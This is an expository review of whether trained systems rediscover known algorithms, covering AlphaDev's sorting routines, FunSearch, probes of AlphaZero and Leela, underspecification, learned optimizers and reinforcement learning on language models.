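### How new were the sorting routines?

Mankowitz and colleagues also reported a proof by exhaustive search that no routine for sorting three numbers has fewer than 17 instructions. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) gave two counterexamples, one with 14 instructions and one with 15. The first uses a loop and reads a memory location more than once. The second looks up each number's final position in a small table, using instructions that don't appear in AlphaDev's routines. So 17 is not the minimum for the processor as a whole, although it may be under AlphaDev's restrictions.

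It does hold in the more precise setting of *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (Ullrich and Hack, 2024), which allows only copying, comparing and conditional moves, and doesn't count memory reads or writes. The shortest routine for three numbers then has 11 instructions, or 17 with the three reads and three writes. Ullrich and Hack proved that four numbers need at least 20 instructions, or 28 with reads and writes. The human benchmark already had 28, so AlphaDev could not have shortened it.

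Routines with more instructions were sometimes faster. Neri wrote a straightforward C++ version that two compilers turned into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's routine. In six comparisons on different machines and compilers, AlphaDev's routine took between 6 and 29 per cent longer than Neri's.

Ullrich and Hack found their routines with a version of A*, the textbook search method described for Sokoban. Their search ran on an ordinary notebook computer and was about a hundred times faster than AlphaDev. It could also list every shortest routine for three numbers, whereas AlphaDev returns one. In the example they print, the first eight of the 11 instructions are two standard compare-and-swaps, and only the last three differ. So a search with no training also found most of a sorting network followed by a shortcut.

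Mankowitz and colleagues replaced AlphaDev's learning algorithm with a search that makes random edits to a program. The search failed to find the shortest routines for sorting three, four or five numbers when it started from nothing, but it matched AlphaDev on all three, using less computation, when it started from a known sorting network. The new routines for fixed lengths are therefore close enough to the known ones for random editing to reach them. AlphaDev's advantage was clearest for lists of varying length, where its solution differed most from the human one. For these lists, the search produced slower routines than AlphaDev even when it started from a good program.

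### Packing rules written by a language model

FunSearch, a 2023 system from Google DeepMind, also produces readable algorithms, but it does not train a policy on reward. A language model with fixed weights rewrites programs, and the system keeps those that score well. One of its bin-packing rules is the mixture of best fit and first fit described earlier. When Herrmann and Pallez tested it, it used about 2 per cent fewer bins than best fit on lists of 500 items but did worse than best fit on lists of fewer than 90. A second rule, for bins of capacity 100 and a different distribution of item sizes, is only a few lines of code but much harder to understand. One line subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it, and Herrmann and Pallez had to run experiments to find out what the rule does. If an item exactly fills a bin, the rule puts it there, as best fit would. Otherwise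 it roughly follows worst fit, which uses the emptiest bin already in use, but it opens a new bin if the item would leave less than about 20 units free. This description is only approximate. Herrmann and Pallez then wrote simple rules with two adjustable thresholds, which used slightly fewer bins than FunSearch's on both distributions. They also cite *Beyond the Hype* (2025), which found that many packing rules evolved by language models do poorly on problems unlike those used to develop them.

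## Chess: human evaluation terms inside AlphaZero

AlphaTensor and AlphaDev output algorithms that people can read, but a chess network outputs only move probabilities and an estimate of who will win. Chess is still a good test of rediscovery, because programmers have written down in detail what people think makes a position good. Researchers have looked for those criteria inside AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules and the results of games against itself.

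### What a hand-written evaluation measures

A traditional chess program can rarely search to the end of the game, so it needs a score for the positions where its search stops. The formula that provides this score is its evaluation function. Stockfish 8, a leading program that AlphaZero beat convincingly, had a carefully hand-crafted one, according to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022). Stockfish 12 was the first version to include a neural network. Four of the terms in Stockfish 8's evaluation are:

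- Material, the total value of a player's pieces. The simplest version counts 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen.
- King safety, which depends on the enemy pieces attacking squares around the king and on the pawns sheltering it.
- Mobility, which depends on how many squares the pieces attack.
- Threats, such as undefended pieces that the opponent could capture.

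Each term compares the two players. Stockfish gives it one value for the middle game and another for the endgame, then averages them according to how far the game has progressed. Suppose White is a pawn ahead but has an exposed king, and the game is halfway between the two phases. With invented numbers, measured in pawns, the calculation might be:

| Term | Middle game | Endgame | Halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
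| Material | +1.0 | +1.2 | +1.1 |
| King safety | −0.8 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Mobility | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Threats | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Total | +0.3 | +1.3 | +0.8 |

Stockfish scores positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn (*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, 2023), so this position would score 80.

### Searching AlphaZero for the terms

AlphaZero's reward contains none of the human evaluation terms. This kind of training led to superhuman play in chess but failed on large Nim boards.

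McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether the terms could be read from the network's activations:

1. They took positions from 100,000 human games and calculated the terms for each position. They used the components of Stockfish 8's evaluation and 116 concepts of their own, such as whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move.
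2. They ran the positions through AlphaZero's network, without its tree search, and recorded the 16,384 activations after each of its 20 layers.
3. For each term and layer, they trained a linear probe, with a penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero.
4. They tested the probes on 30,000 other positions.
5. They repeated this for copies of the network saved during a million training steps.

They scored most probes by r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average. For yes-or-no concepts, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing scored 0.

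The study had three controls. Probes on the raw board measured what a linear formula could read without the network, probes on an untrained network measured what random weights could contribute, and probes trained on random targets scored zero everywhere. The test positions stayed the same, so any change in a probe's score during training had to come from the network.

### Which terms the probes could read

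In an earlier, longer version of the study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report results for many individual terms. The table covers the trained network.

| Term | Result |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score | r² above 0.75 after ten layers |
| Can the player capture the enemy queen? | High accuracy |
| Does the opponent threaten mate in one? | Accuracy rises throughout the network |
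| Threats | Fairly low r², which peaks early and then drops |
| Imbalance (for example, two bishops against a bishop and a knight) | Peaks in an early layer, then drops |
| Number of pawns on squares of the bishop's colour | Low even at its peak |

Most concepts were hard to decode from the network until about 32,000 training steps. After that, decoding accuracy usually rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off. The later layers may therefore choose moves or compute features that are not on the list of concepts.

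The result for the total score is less impressive than it seems because the total includes material, and a probe that recovered little else might still predict much of it. Removing material from the total would show how well the probe recovers the rest.

Low scores are also hard to interpret. The probe can easily predict either player's 1–3–3–5–9 count from the raw board, but it can predict the difference between the two counts only after AlphaZero has trained. Since a linear formula could calculate that difference exactly by subtracting one count from the other, the probe's failure on the raw board must come from the penalty on its weights, not from missing information. The same penalty may explain some of the poor results for pawns, because there are usually more pawns on the board than any other type of piece.

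In all 12 of the cases where the probe most overestimated Stockfish's total score for White, White could take Black's queen. McGrath and colleagues suggest that this reflects how the two programs search. Stockfish searches deeper during a series of captures, so its evaluation doesn't need to account for the next one. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through the series, so its network has to account for the next capture. If so, the network learned a variant of the human evaluation suited to AlphaZero's search.

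### Readable terms and used terms

To relate the terms to AlphaZero's judgements, McGrath and colleagues fitted a simple formula to its value output:

estimated value = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b),

where each c is a difference between the players, such as the number of extra rooks, and each w is a fitted weight. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. If a rook's weight were 1.0, for example, being a rook ahead would give a value of 0.76. After 128,000 training steps, the fitted weights for the pieces approached the values that people commonly use.

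They then fitted the formula to six of Stockfish's broader terms. Material mattered early in training, while the weights for king safety, mobility and threats grew substantially only from about 32,000 steps. Imbalance had a final weight near zero, even though the probes could detect it in early layers. It may be an intermediate result that later layers use and discard, or have no effect on the decision.

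The fitted weights are good evidence that AlphaZero's judgements agree with the usual piece values, but weaker evidence that the network adds those values up. Extra material helps to win games, so any accurate predictor of results would probably give similar weights.

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure correlation. A probe could be detecting something that merely accompanies a concept in ordinary games, and testing it on new positions from the same source would not reveal this error. Changing the board to test a concept is also difficult. If a queen shields its king from attack, moving the queen to safety exposes the king to check, so two concepts change at once. Editing the activations avoids this problem but may put the network into a state that no real position produces.

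Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried editing the activations. They used a collection of puzzles grouped by strategic theme, such as vacating a square for another piece, with 100 positions per theme. For each theme they found a vector v, a direction in the network's activations z, and replaced z with

(1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖/‖v‖)v,

where ‖z‖ is the length of z, and α and β set the size of the change. AlphaZero then solved more of the theme's puzzles, especially when v had distinguished the theme well in earlier tests.

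This suggests that the concepts affect AlphaZero's moves, but the edit also shrank the original activations. With β at 0.01, the setting that worked best overall, it shrank them by an amount 100 times the length of the vector it added. Repeating the test with random vectors would show how much of the improvement came from the concepts.

### Openings in training and in history

AlphaZero's range of first moves narrowed during training, while the range in recorded human games widened over the centuries. McGrath and colleagues measured this range by entropy, where 2 raised to the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally likely moves. AlphaZero began with all 20 legal moves equally likely and ended with the equivalent of about seven. In human games, the equivalent number rose from 1.3 between 1400 and 1800 to 3.7 at the end of the twentieth century. Early players overwhelmingly opened with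 the king's pawn (e4), and alternatives became popular later.

The comparison is rough. The database has only 135 games from before 1800, and they come from relatively expert players, while AlphaZero's record includes weak games from early in training. The researchers also added random noise to self-play, which spreads out AlphaZero's final choices.

AlphaZero settled on a reply to the Ruy Lopez opening much more directly than people did. For many years, human experts considered the Berlin defence slightly worse than the main alternative, a pawn move to a6, but they now consider the two about equal. Two of four AlphaZero training runs gave the Berlin defence about 90 per cent of the probability, and the other two gave the pawn move nearly as much. As with the routing networks that travelled in opposite directions, training made an arbitrary choice between equally good options. The concepts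 were more stable, with a second training run producing similar probe results.

Before seeing the study's other results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, compared games between copies of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He judged that the copy from 16,000 steps had a crude understanding of material and the copy from 32,000 a solid one, and that by 64,000 steps AlphaZero had improved mainly in king safety. This matches the order in the fitted formula. Standard opening moves appeared between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps, after AlphaZero had learned basic piece values.

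### Concepts that were new to grandmasters

Probes for human terms can't find ideas that people have never named. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut et al., 2025) therefore looks for concepts without using human labels.

They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. For each, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected. They looked for a vector v with few nonzero entries such that

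v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step,

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the chosen and rejected lines. In a tiny example with two activations, suppose the chosen line gives (3,1) and then (4,2), and the rejected line gives (1,1) and then (2,3). The vector (1,0) meets the condition because 3 is at least 1 and 4 is at least 2. The vector (0,1) fails at the second step. Two filters then removed most of the candidates:

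- Teachability. The researchers took an early copy of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version on positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, comparing the improvement with that from training on random positions. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.
- Novelty. They checked whether patterns in the network's activations on AlphaZero's games could reconstruct the vector better than patterns from human games could. This removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

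The novelty filter compares how well two samples of games represent a vector inside AlphaZero's network, so a known idea that is rare in human games could still pass.

One concept involved sacrificing material for a lasting advantage. In an example position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then retreated to e3. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, 9 points of material for 6, and still have the better position. Without the weakened king, the same sacrifice would lose. Provoking a weakness is a familiar idea, so the novelty is in combining it with the sacrifice. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear exactly what the positions illustrating this concept have in common.

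Four of the world's top grandmasters took part in the teaching test. Each tried puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
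| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but this looks too small. If each score changed by a whole number of puzzles, the standard error across the 13 concepts would be at least 0.32. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but much weaker evidence than the seven standard errors implied by the reported figure.

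The grandmasters' test also had no control group, unlike the test on the early copy of AlphaZero. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned to look for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues raise both possibilities and describe the result as a proof of concept. A control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would help to show whether the players improved because they learned the concepts.

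### Look-ahead inside Leela

Researchers have run more direct causal tests on Leela Chess Zero, the engine Zhou and Riis tried on a Nim-like chess position. Its policy network, like AlphaZero's, learned from self-play to imitate a tree search, whereas the Sokoban network had no search program to learn from. Finding look-ahead inside Leela's policy network is still informative, because the network chooses a move from a single position without running the search.

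In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a version of Leela that is a transformer with 15 layers and a separate set of activations for each square. They tested it on puzzles that it solves but that are difficult for a weaker network. For a puzzle in which Leela moves, the opponent replies and Leela moves again, they slightly altered the position so that the original solution no longer worked. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered position into the network's calculation for the original.

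Copying the activations for the square where Leela's second move would land greatly reduced the probability of the correct first move. Parts of the network also carry information from that square back to the square of the first move, and blocking this connection had an unusually large effect. A probe predicted Leela's best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. These results are strong evidence that the network uses information about future moves, at least in puzzles with one clearly best line.

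*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the seventh move, counting both players' moves. Accuracy was low that far ahead but still better than for a network with random weights. The effects depended heavily on the type of puzzle, including whether successive moves landed on the same square. Probes could also detect the opponent's replies, but changing the activations on the squares of those replies had no significant direct effect when Leela's own moves involved different squares. When a puzzle had two promising lines, disrupting one often made Leela choose the other.

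But look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied Leela's output stage to its earlier layers to see which move each layer favoured. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the correct solution but the final output did not. Leela still showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles. In 87.3 per cent of them, the solution involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually chose a quieter move instead.

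The training objective doesn't explain why Leela missed these puzzles, because the search results used as training targets would have put almost all the probability on the correct move. Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's late layers increasingly favoured safer concepts over aggressive ones. When they changed the activations to counter this preference, Leela solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had missed.

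This is better evidence than a probe can give that something like the human idea of safety affects the network's moves. It doesn't show that Leela calculates king safety with Stockfish's formula. The same push could also make Leela sacrifice pieces where a quiet move is correct, so the recovered puzzles alone don't show that it would play better overall.

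## Why training reaches a known rule in some cases and another strategy in others

The objective alone can't explain why Leela tends to play quiet moves, why two routing networks build routes in opposite directions around the map, or why training finds a knapsack threshold but not the nim-sum. The result may also depend on how many policies earn nearly the best score, which of them gradient training reaches most easily, what the inputs and network design make easy to express, and which mistakes lower the score on the training problems.

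### Many policies with the same score

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. One of its examples is an epidemic forecast. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts are enough to estimate this growth rate, but not β and D separately. A model with β = 0.3 and D = 10 fits the early data as well as one with β = 0.7 and D = 2, because both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day. But the first model predicts that 30 per cent of the population will have the disease at the peak, and the second predicts less than 5 per cent.

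They also trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, using labelled examples rather than reward. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. On ordinary images, accuracy averaged 75.9 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, it averaged 19.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones. Even on ordinary images, two copies gave different labels 16 per cent of the time.

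D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification, where the training data don't determine which strategy a model learns, from cases where the data reward a shortcut. If the data reward a shortcut, all copies of the model should learn it and fail in the same way. Copies that fail in different ways indicate underspecification.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports this kind of comparison on more than 1,000 agents trained by reward to reach a yellow line in a small maze. The researchers tested 100 of these agents, which differed only in random seed, in mazes containing a yellow gem and a line of another colour. When the line was red, most agents strongly preferred the gem, which suggests they relied more on colour than on shape. When it was green, many went to the line and others to the gem, and most still navigated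 efficiently.

The explanation is that the network receives colour as separate red, green and blue grids, and yellow appears in both the red and the green grid. An agent that detects the yellow line through the green grid will also respond to a green line. In mazes with a black background, an agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. The apparent preference for shape was therefore largely an arbitrary choice of colour channel. Some policies were also very rare. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable, so a comparison of five or ten runs would probably have missed it.

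The random seed can affect which strategy a policy learns, and the difference can matter in practice. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), robot policies learned to put a peg into a hole. With some seeds, the policy turned the peg round by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again, which worked in simulation but tended to fail on a real robot. The researchers trained several policies and kept the one that performed best with random errors in its actions.

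Policies can differ internally even when they behave identically. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained networks to imitate an optimal policy and used verification software to find ones that visit the same states and take the same actions. Some of these networks differed in which inputs affected their outputs most. That is only indirect evidence that they compute their actions differently, because the comparison measures sensitivity to small changes in the input.

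### When independent runs agree

Independent training runs can converge on the same strategy because few good ones exist, or because they all get stuck in the same place. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that every policy they trained separately on the Atari game Seaquest patrolled near the sea floor. When they trained a group of policies together and rewarded each for behaving differently from the others, they found a higher-scoring strategy. The separate runs probably missed it because patrolling near the sea floor was easier to reach.

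The training algorithm also affects how much runs differ. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) measured the divergence between runs by comparing their policies' action probabilities in the states those policies visit. Their method makes a policy more random where two estimates of future reward disagree, and less random as the estimates converge. On 18 control tasks, it reduced divergence by up to a factor of 100 while keeping performance competitive. Some of that reduction may come from the added randomness, since two nearly random policies always have similar action probabilities. But if the algorithm can change how much runs differ on the same task with the same reward, the number of good policies can't fully explain those differences.

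Counting the best policies therefore gives a firm prediction only in extreme cases, such as Strassen's method for 2 × 2 matrices. When thousands of methods are equally good, as for 4 × 4 matrices, counting them doesn't show which one training will find.

### What gradient training finds first

Gradient training changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in that weight would improve the score. As a result, it favours some solutions over others that fit equally well. D'Amour and colleagues note that when a model is a weighted sum of fixed features, training that starts with all weights at zero leads to the solution with the smallest weights.

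Suppose a model should output a number s. One input is s and the other is s/10, so the output is a × s + b × s/10, where a and b are the weights. Any weights with a + b/10 = 1 give the correct output, including a = 1 with b = 0, and a = 0 with b = 10. If both weights start at zero, each training step moves a ten times as far as b, because the input it multiplies is ten times as large. Training ends with a at about 0.99 and b at about 0.10, so 99 per cent of the output comes from the first input. If the units were changed so that the second input was ten times as large as the first, 99 per cent would come from the second.

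In deep networks, the preference is harder to calculate, and researchers use the term "simplicity bias" for the general tendency to learn some simple functions first. These functions are not always the ones with the shortest descriptions. The nim-sum rule takes one sentence to explain, but a network gains almost nothing by learning part of it. A weighted sum of a thousand features of a chess position would be useless to a human player, but a network can calculate it in a single layer and improve it one weight at a time.

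Dantzig's rule is easy in both senses. A policy that starts to prefer valuable items packs slightly more value into the knapsack, and one that also starts to avoid large items packs more still, so each step towards ranking items by value per size earns more reward. Whether partial progress towards a rule earns reward may explain the knapsack and Nim results better than the length of either rule does.

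Trial and error is another obstacle, because a policy can learn only from actions it has tried. Kong and colleagues therefore began training on the secretary problem with short sequences.

Even when a network can learn a general rule, a particular training run may not find it. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes networks trained to add numbers and tested on longer numbers than those in their training data. Across random seeds, the runs split into successes and failures instead of clustering around an average. The most common result jumped sharply at a certain network size, while the average rose more smoothly. A researcher who trained one network of each size could therefore mistake a change in the odds of success for a sudden new ability.

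### What the inputs and the network make easy to express

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) compares networks that could satisfy their training data with either of two short rules about strings of brackets. The "equal count" rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The "nested" rule also requires every closing bracket to close one that is already open. The training data contained no strings like )(, which pass the first rule but fail the second.

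On strings where the equal-count and nested rules give different answers, 66 of 270 transformers followed the equal-count rule perfectly. Of these, 61 had one layer, none had two and five had three. Another 28 followed the nested rule with at least 90 per cent accuracy, of which 15 had two layers and 13 had three. The number of units per layer made no significant difference. LSTMs consistently followed the nested rule if they had learned the training task almost perfectly. One plausible reason is that an LSTM can keep a running count of open brackets as it reads and detect a closing bracket that has no open bracket to match.

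The network's design can also affect how it carries out a task it has fully learned. One example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2. Earlier researchers had found that transformers place the numbers on circles and add angles, a method now called the Clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that networks also learn other methods, including one called the Pizza. Whether a network learned the Clock or the Pizza depended on the relative strength of its attention and linear layers.

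*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that these networks share one high-level algorithm even though their circuits differ. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because networks can combine the same quantities in the same general way through different internal steps. Whether training found the same rule therefore depends on how detailed the description of the rule is.

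The inputs matter in a similar way, as with the maze agents' colour channels and the histogram that Kong and colleagues gave their knapsack policy.

### Which mistakes the practice problems punish

The video-game agent ran to the end of the level instead of seeking the coin when trained with several different seeds, according to *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), so this preference was not an accident of one run. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Seeking the coin and running to the end earn different rewards only in levels where the coin is not at the end, so training on more levels with the coin in its usual place would not have separated the two goals.

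The amount of training data therefore matters less than how often competing strategies earn different rewards on it. Kong and colleagues used hard inputs from mathematical proofs to create these differences, and retraining POMO on clustered maps changed how it moved between cities.

The same mechanism can push a network away from a textbook rule and towards a more specialised policy, even when the objective is clean. People design heuristics to work on problems of any size and kind, but a network earns reward only on its training distribution. This is why Kong and colleagues' knapsack policies could store a fixed threshold. Similarly, if every training map has 100 cities, a policy that works only at that size loses no reward.

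### Learned optimizers

Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, found several known rules inside the same trained networks. An optimizer is a procedure that adjusts numbers, such as a network's weights, to reduce a measure of error called the loss. The simplest optimizer subtracts from each weight its gradient, the slope of the loss, multiplied by a fixed number called the learning rate. The researchers replaced this rule with a small network with a memory, which received only the gradient. They trained separate optimizers for four tasks: fitting straight-line relationships, finding the lowest point of a curved valley, and training two small classifiers, one of which recognised handwritten digits. On each task, the learned optimizer beat three standard ones tuned for that task.

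If h is the optimizer's memory, g the gradient and x the weight it is adjusting, each step is

new h = F(h, g), and new x = x + w · (new h),

where F and w are learned. For any fixed memory, the change in x depends only on g, so the researchers could plot it. The slope of the plot shows the effective learning rate. They also looked for resting states, where the memory stops changing as long as the gradient stays the same.

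| Mechanism | Effect | How the researchers identified it | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | Carries recent movement forward | Near a resting state, part of the memory follows the textbook formula, new v = βv + αg | All four tasks |
| Gradient clipping | Limits the effect of very large gradients | The plot flattens at both ends | Strong in the curved valley, slight for straight-line fitting |
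| Learning-rate schedule | Changes the step size over time | With the gradient held at zero, the memory still drifts, and the plot becomes steeper and then flatter | Straight-line fitting and digit recognition |
| Learning-rate adaptation | Takes smaller steps when gradients are large | Larger constant gradients lead to resting states with flatter plots | All four tasks, in a different form for digits |

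The learned optimizers take smaller steps after large gradients, as the standard optimizer RMSProp does, but most of them use a new mechanism. Large gradients move their memory towards a different resting state, whereas RMSProp keeps a running average of squared gradients.

The evidence is strongest for momentum. One optimizer for straight-line fitting performed as well as tuned momentum, and its values of α and β matched the best ones for that algorithm. Running only the momentum part of its memory gave almost the same result as running the full optimizer. With more training, the optimizer began to outperform momentum. Momentum was therefore a stage in its training, and anyone who examined only the final version would have reached a different conclusion about rediscovery.

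The other mechanisms are less completely explained. Maheswaranathan and colleagues say they don't fully understand how the parts work together. For digit recognition, the optimizers learned to make smaller changes once the gradient passed a certain size. This happened with several seeds, but the researchers don't know what benefit, if any, it has.

The researchers trained each optimizer by running it for 200 steps, then working backwards through all of them to calculate how each of its weights had affected the average loss. This gave an exact direction of improvement, unlike standard reinforcement learning methods such as REINFORCE, which only estimate it. Each optimizer also received only the input that momentum and RMSProp use, which may have made similar rules more likely.

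Later researchers have trained replacements for parts of reinforcement-learning algorithms. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of doing this. They rated the readability of neural networks "bad", formulas fitted to those networks "medium" and code proposed by a language model "good", but acknowledged that the ratings are subjective.

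The readable algorithms often differed little from known ones. The language model's search needed a hand-designed algorithm to start from, and in one test its best optimizer was very similar to its starting point, the standard optimizer Adam. When replacing part of PPO, the language model's versions did worse than the neural networks on the training tasks but better on unfamiliar ones. Both readable approaches failed badly on an optimizer with 12 inputs, including several that standard optimizers don't use. Readable algorithms were therefore hardest to produce where a learned algorithm had the most room to differ from a textbook one. Goldie and colleagues trained each algorithm only once, and they used o3-mini, a language model from early 2025, so newer models might do better.

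### Language models trained on checkable answers

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve language models at mathematics and programming. In the simplest version, a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. This reward gives no hints about method. But unlike AlphaZero, which began with random play, a language model has already learned from a vast amount of human text. If it solves an equation by a textbook method after training, this isn't rediscovery, because the method was probably in that text.

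Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, studied whether training creates new strategies or makes existing ones more frequent. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose that before training, a model solves problem A in 10 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. After training, it solves A in 80 per cent of attempts and never solves B. Its pass@1 has risen from 6 to 40 per cent, but its pass@128 has fallen from about 96 to 50 per cent.

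In mathematics, programming and questions about images, trained models solved more problems than their base models in one attempt, but fewer when both had many attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. On a mathematics benchmark called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

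The base models seem to have solved problems through valid reasoning rather than lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct responses to 25 school-level problems it rarely solved, and for 24 of them found at least one response with valid reasoning. The choice of learning algorithm made little difference. They tested six, and with each one the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

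A model with 7 billion weights solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested after it learned from the written reasoning of a stronger model. The limit on reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from what the model tries during training, not from what its network can represent. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem, eight attempts will all fail 99 per cent of the time and earn the same reward, so comparing them doesn't indicate how the model should improve.

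Saying that a solution was "already in the base model" means little without a limit on the number of attempts. A player that picks legal moves at random has some chance of playing a perfect game of chess, but nobody would say it already knows how. Yue and colleagues used at most about a thousand attempts for most of their comparisons, so they can meaningfully claim that training mostly strengthened solutions the base model could produce in a practical number of attempts.

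*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which controls the order or difficulty of the training problems, can take a model beyond what its base model can do. This would fit the secretary experiments, where practice on short sequences made longer ones learnable. It would also fit the 2025 results if the obstacle is that models rarely find a solution to a hard problem by chance. Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights and left open whether much more training would let a model overtake its base, so they don't establish a limit on what today's much more capable models can learn.

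### Does the written reasoning stay readable?

Language models often write out their reasoning before answering, but a reward for correct answers doesn't require that text to remain readable. Any readability comes from the human text the model was first trained on, unless developers add a separate reward for it. While the reasoning is readable, it seems to make a language model's strategies much easier to inspect than POMO's or AlphaZero's.

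In the 2025 experiments, the researchers could still follow the trained model's reasoning well enough to judge it, and they found a valid argument for 23 of the 25 school-level problems they checked. They also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's answers. On two competition problems, those answers resembled the ones the base model was already most likely to write. This suggests that training had not produced a private notation, though two problems are a very small sample and longer training could have a different effect.

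Readable reasoning may also have little influence on what a model does. *Why2Speak* (2026) measures how far a model's actions depend on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. Three training runs rewarded for accuracy gave values of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Three runs rewarded for faithfulness, meaning that the reasoning should match the basis of the decision, gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The average was about 0.06 higher with the faithfulness reward, but this could easily be due to chance, because there were only three runs of each kind and the accuracy runs differed from each other by up to 0.18.
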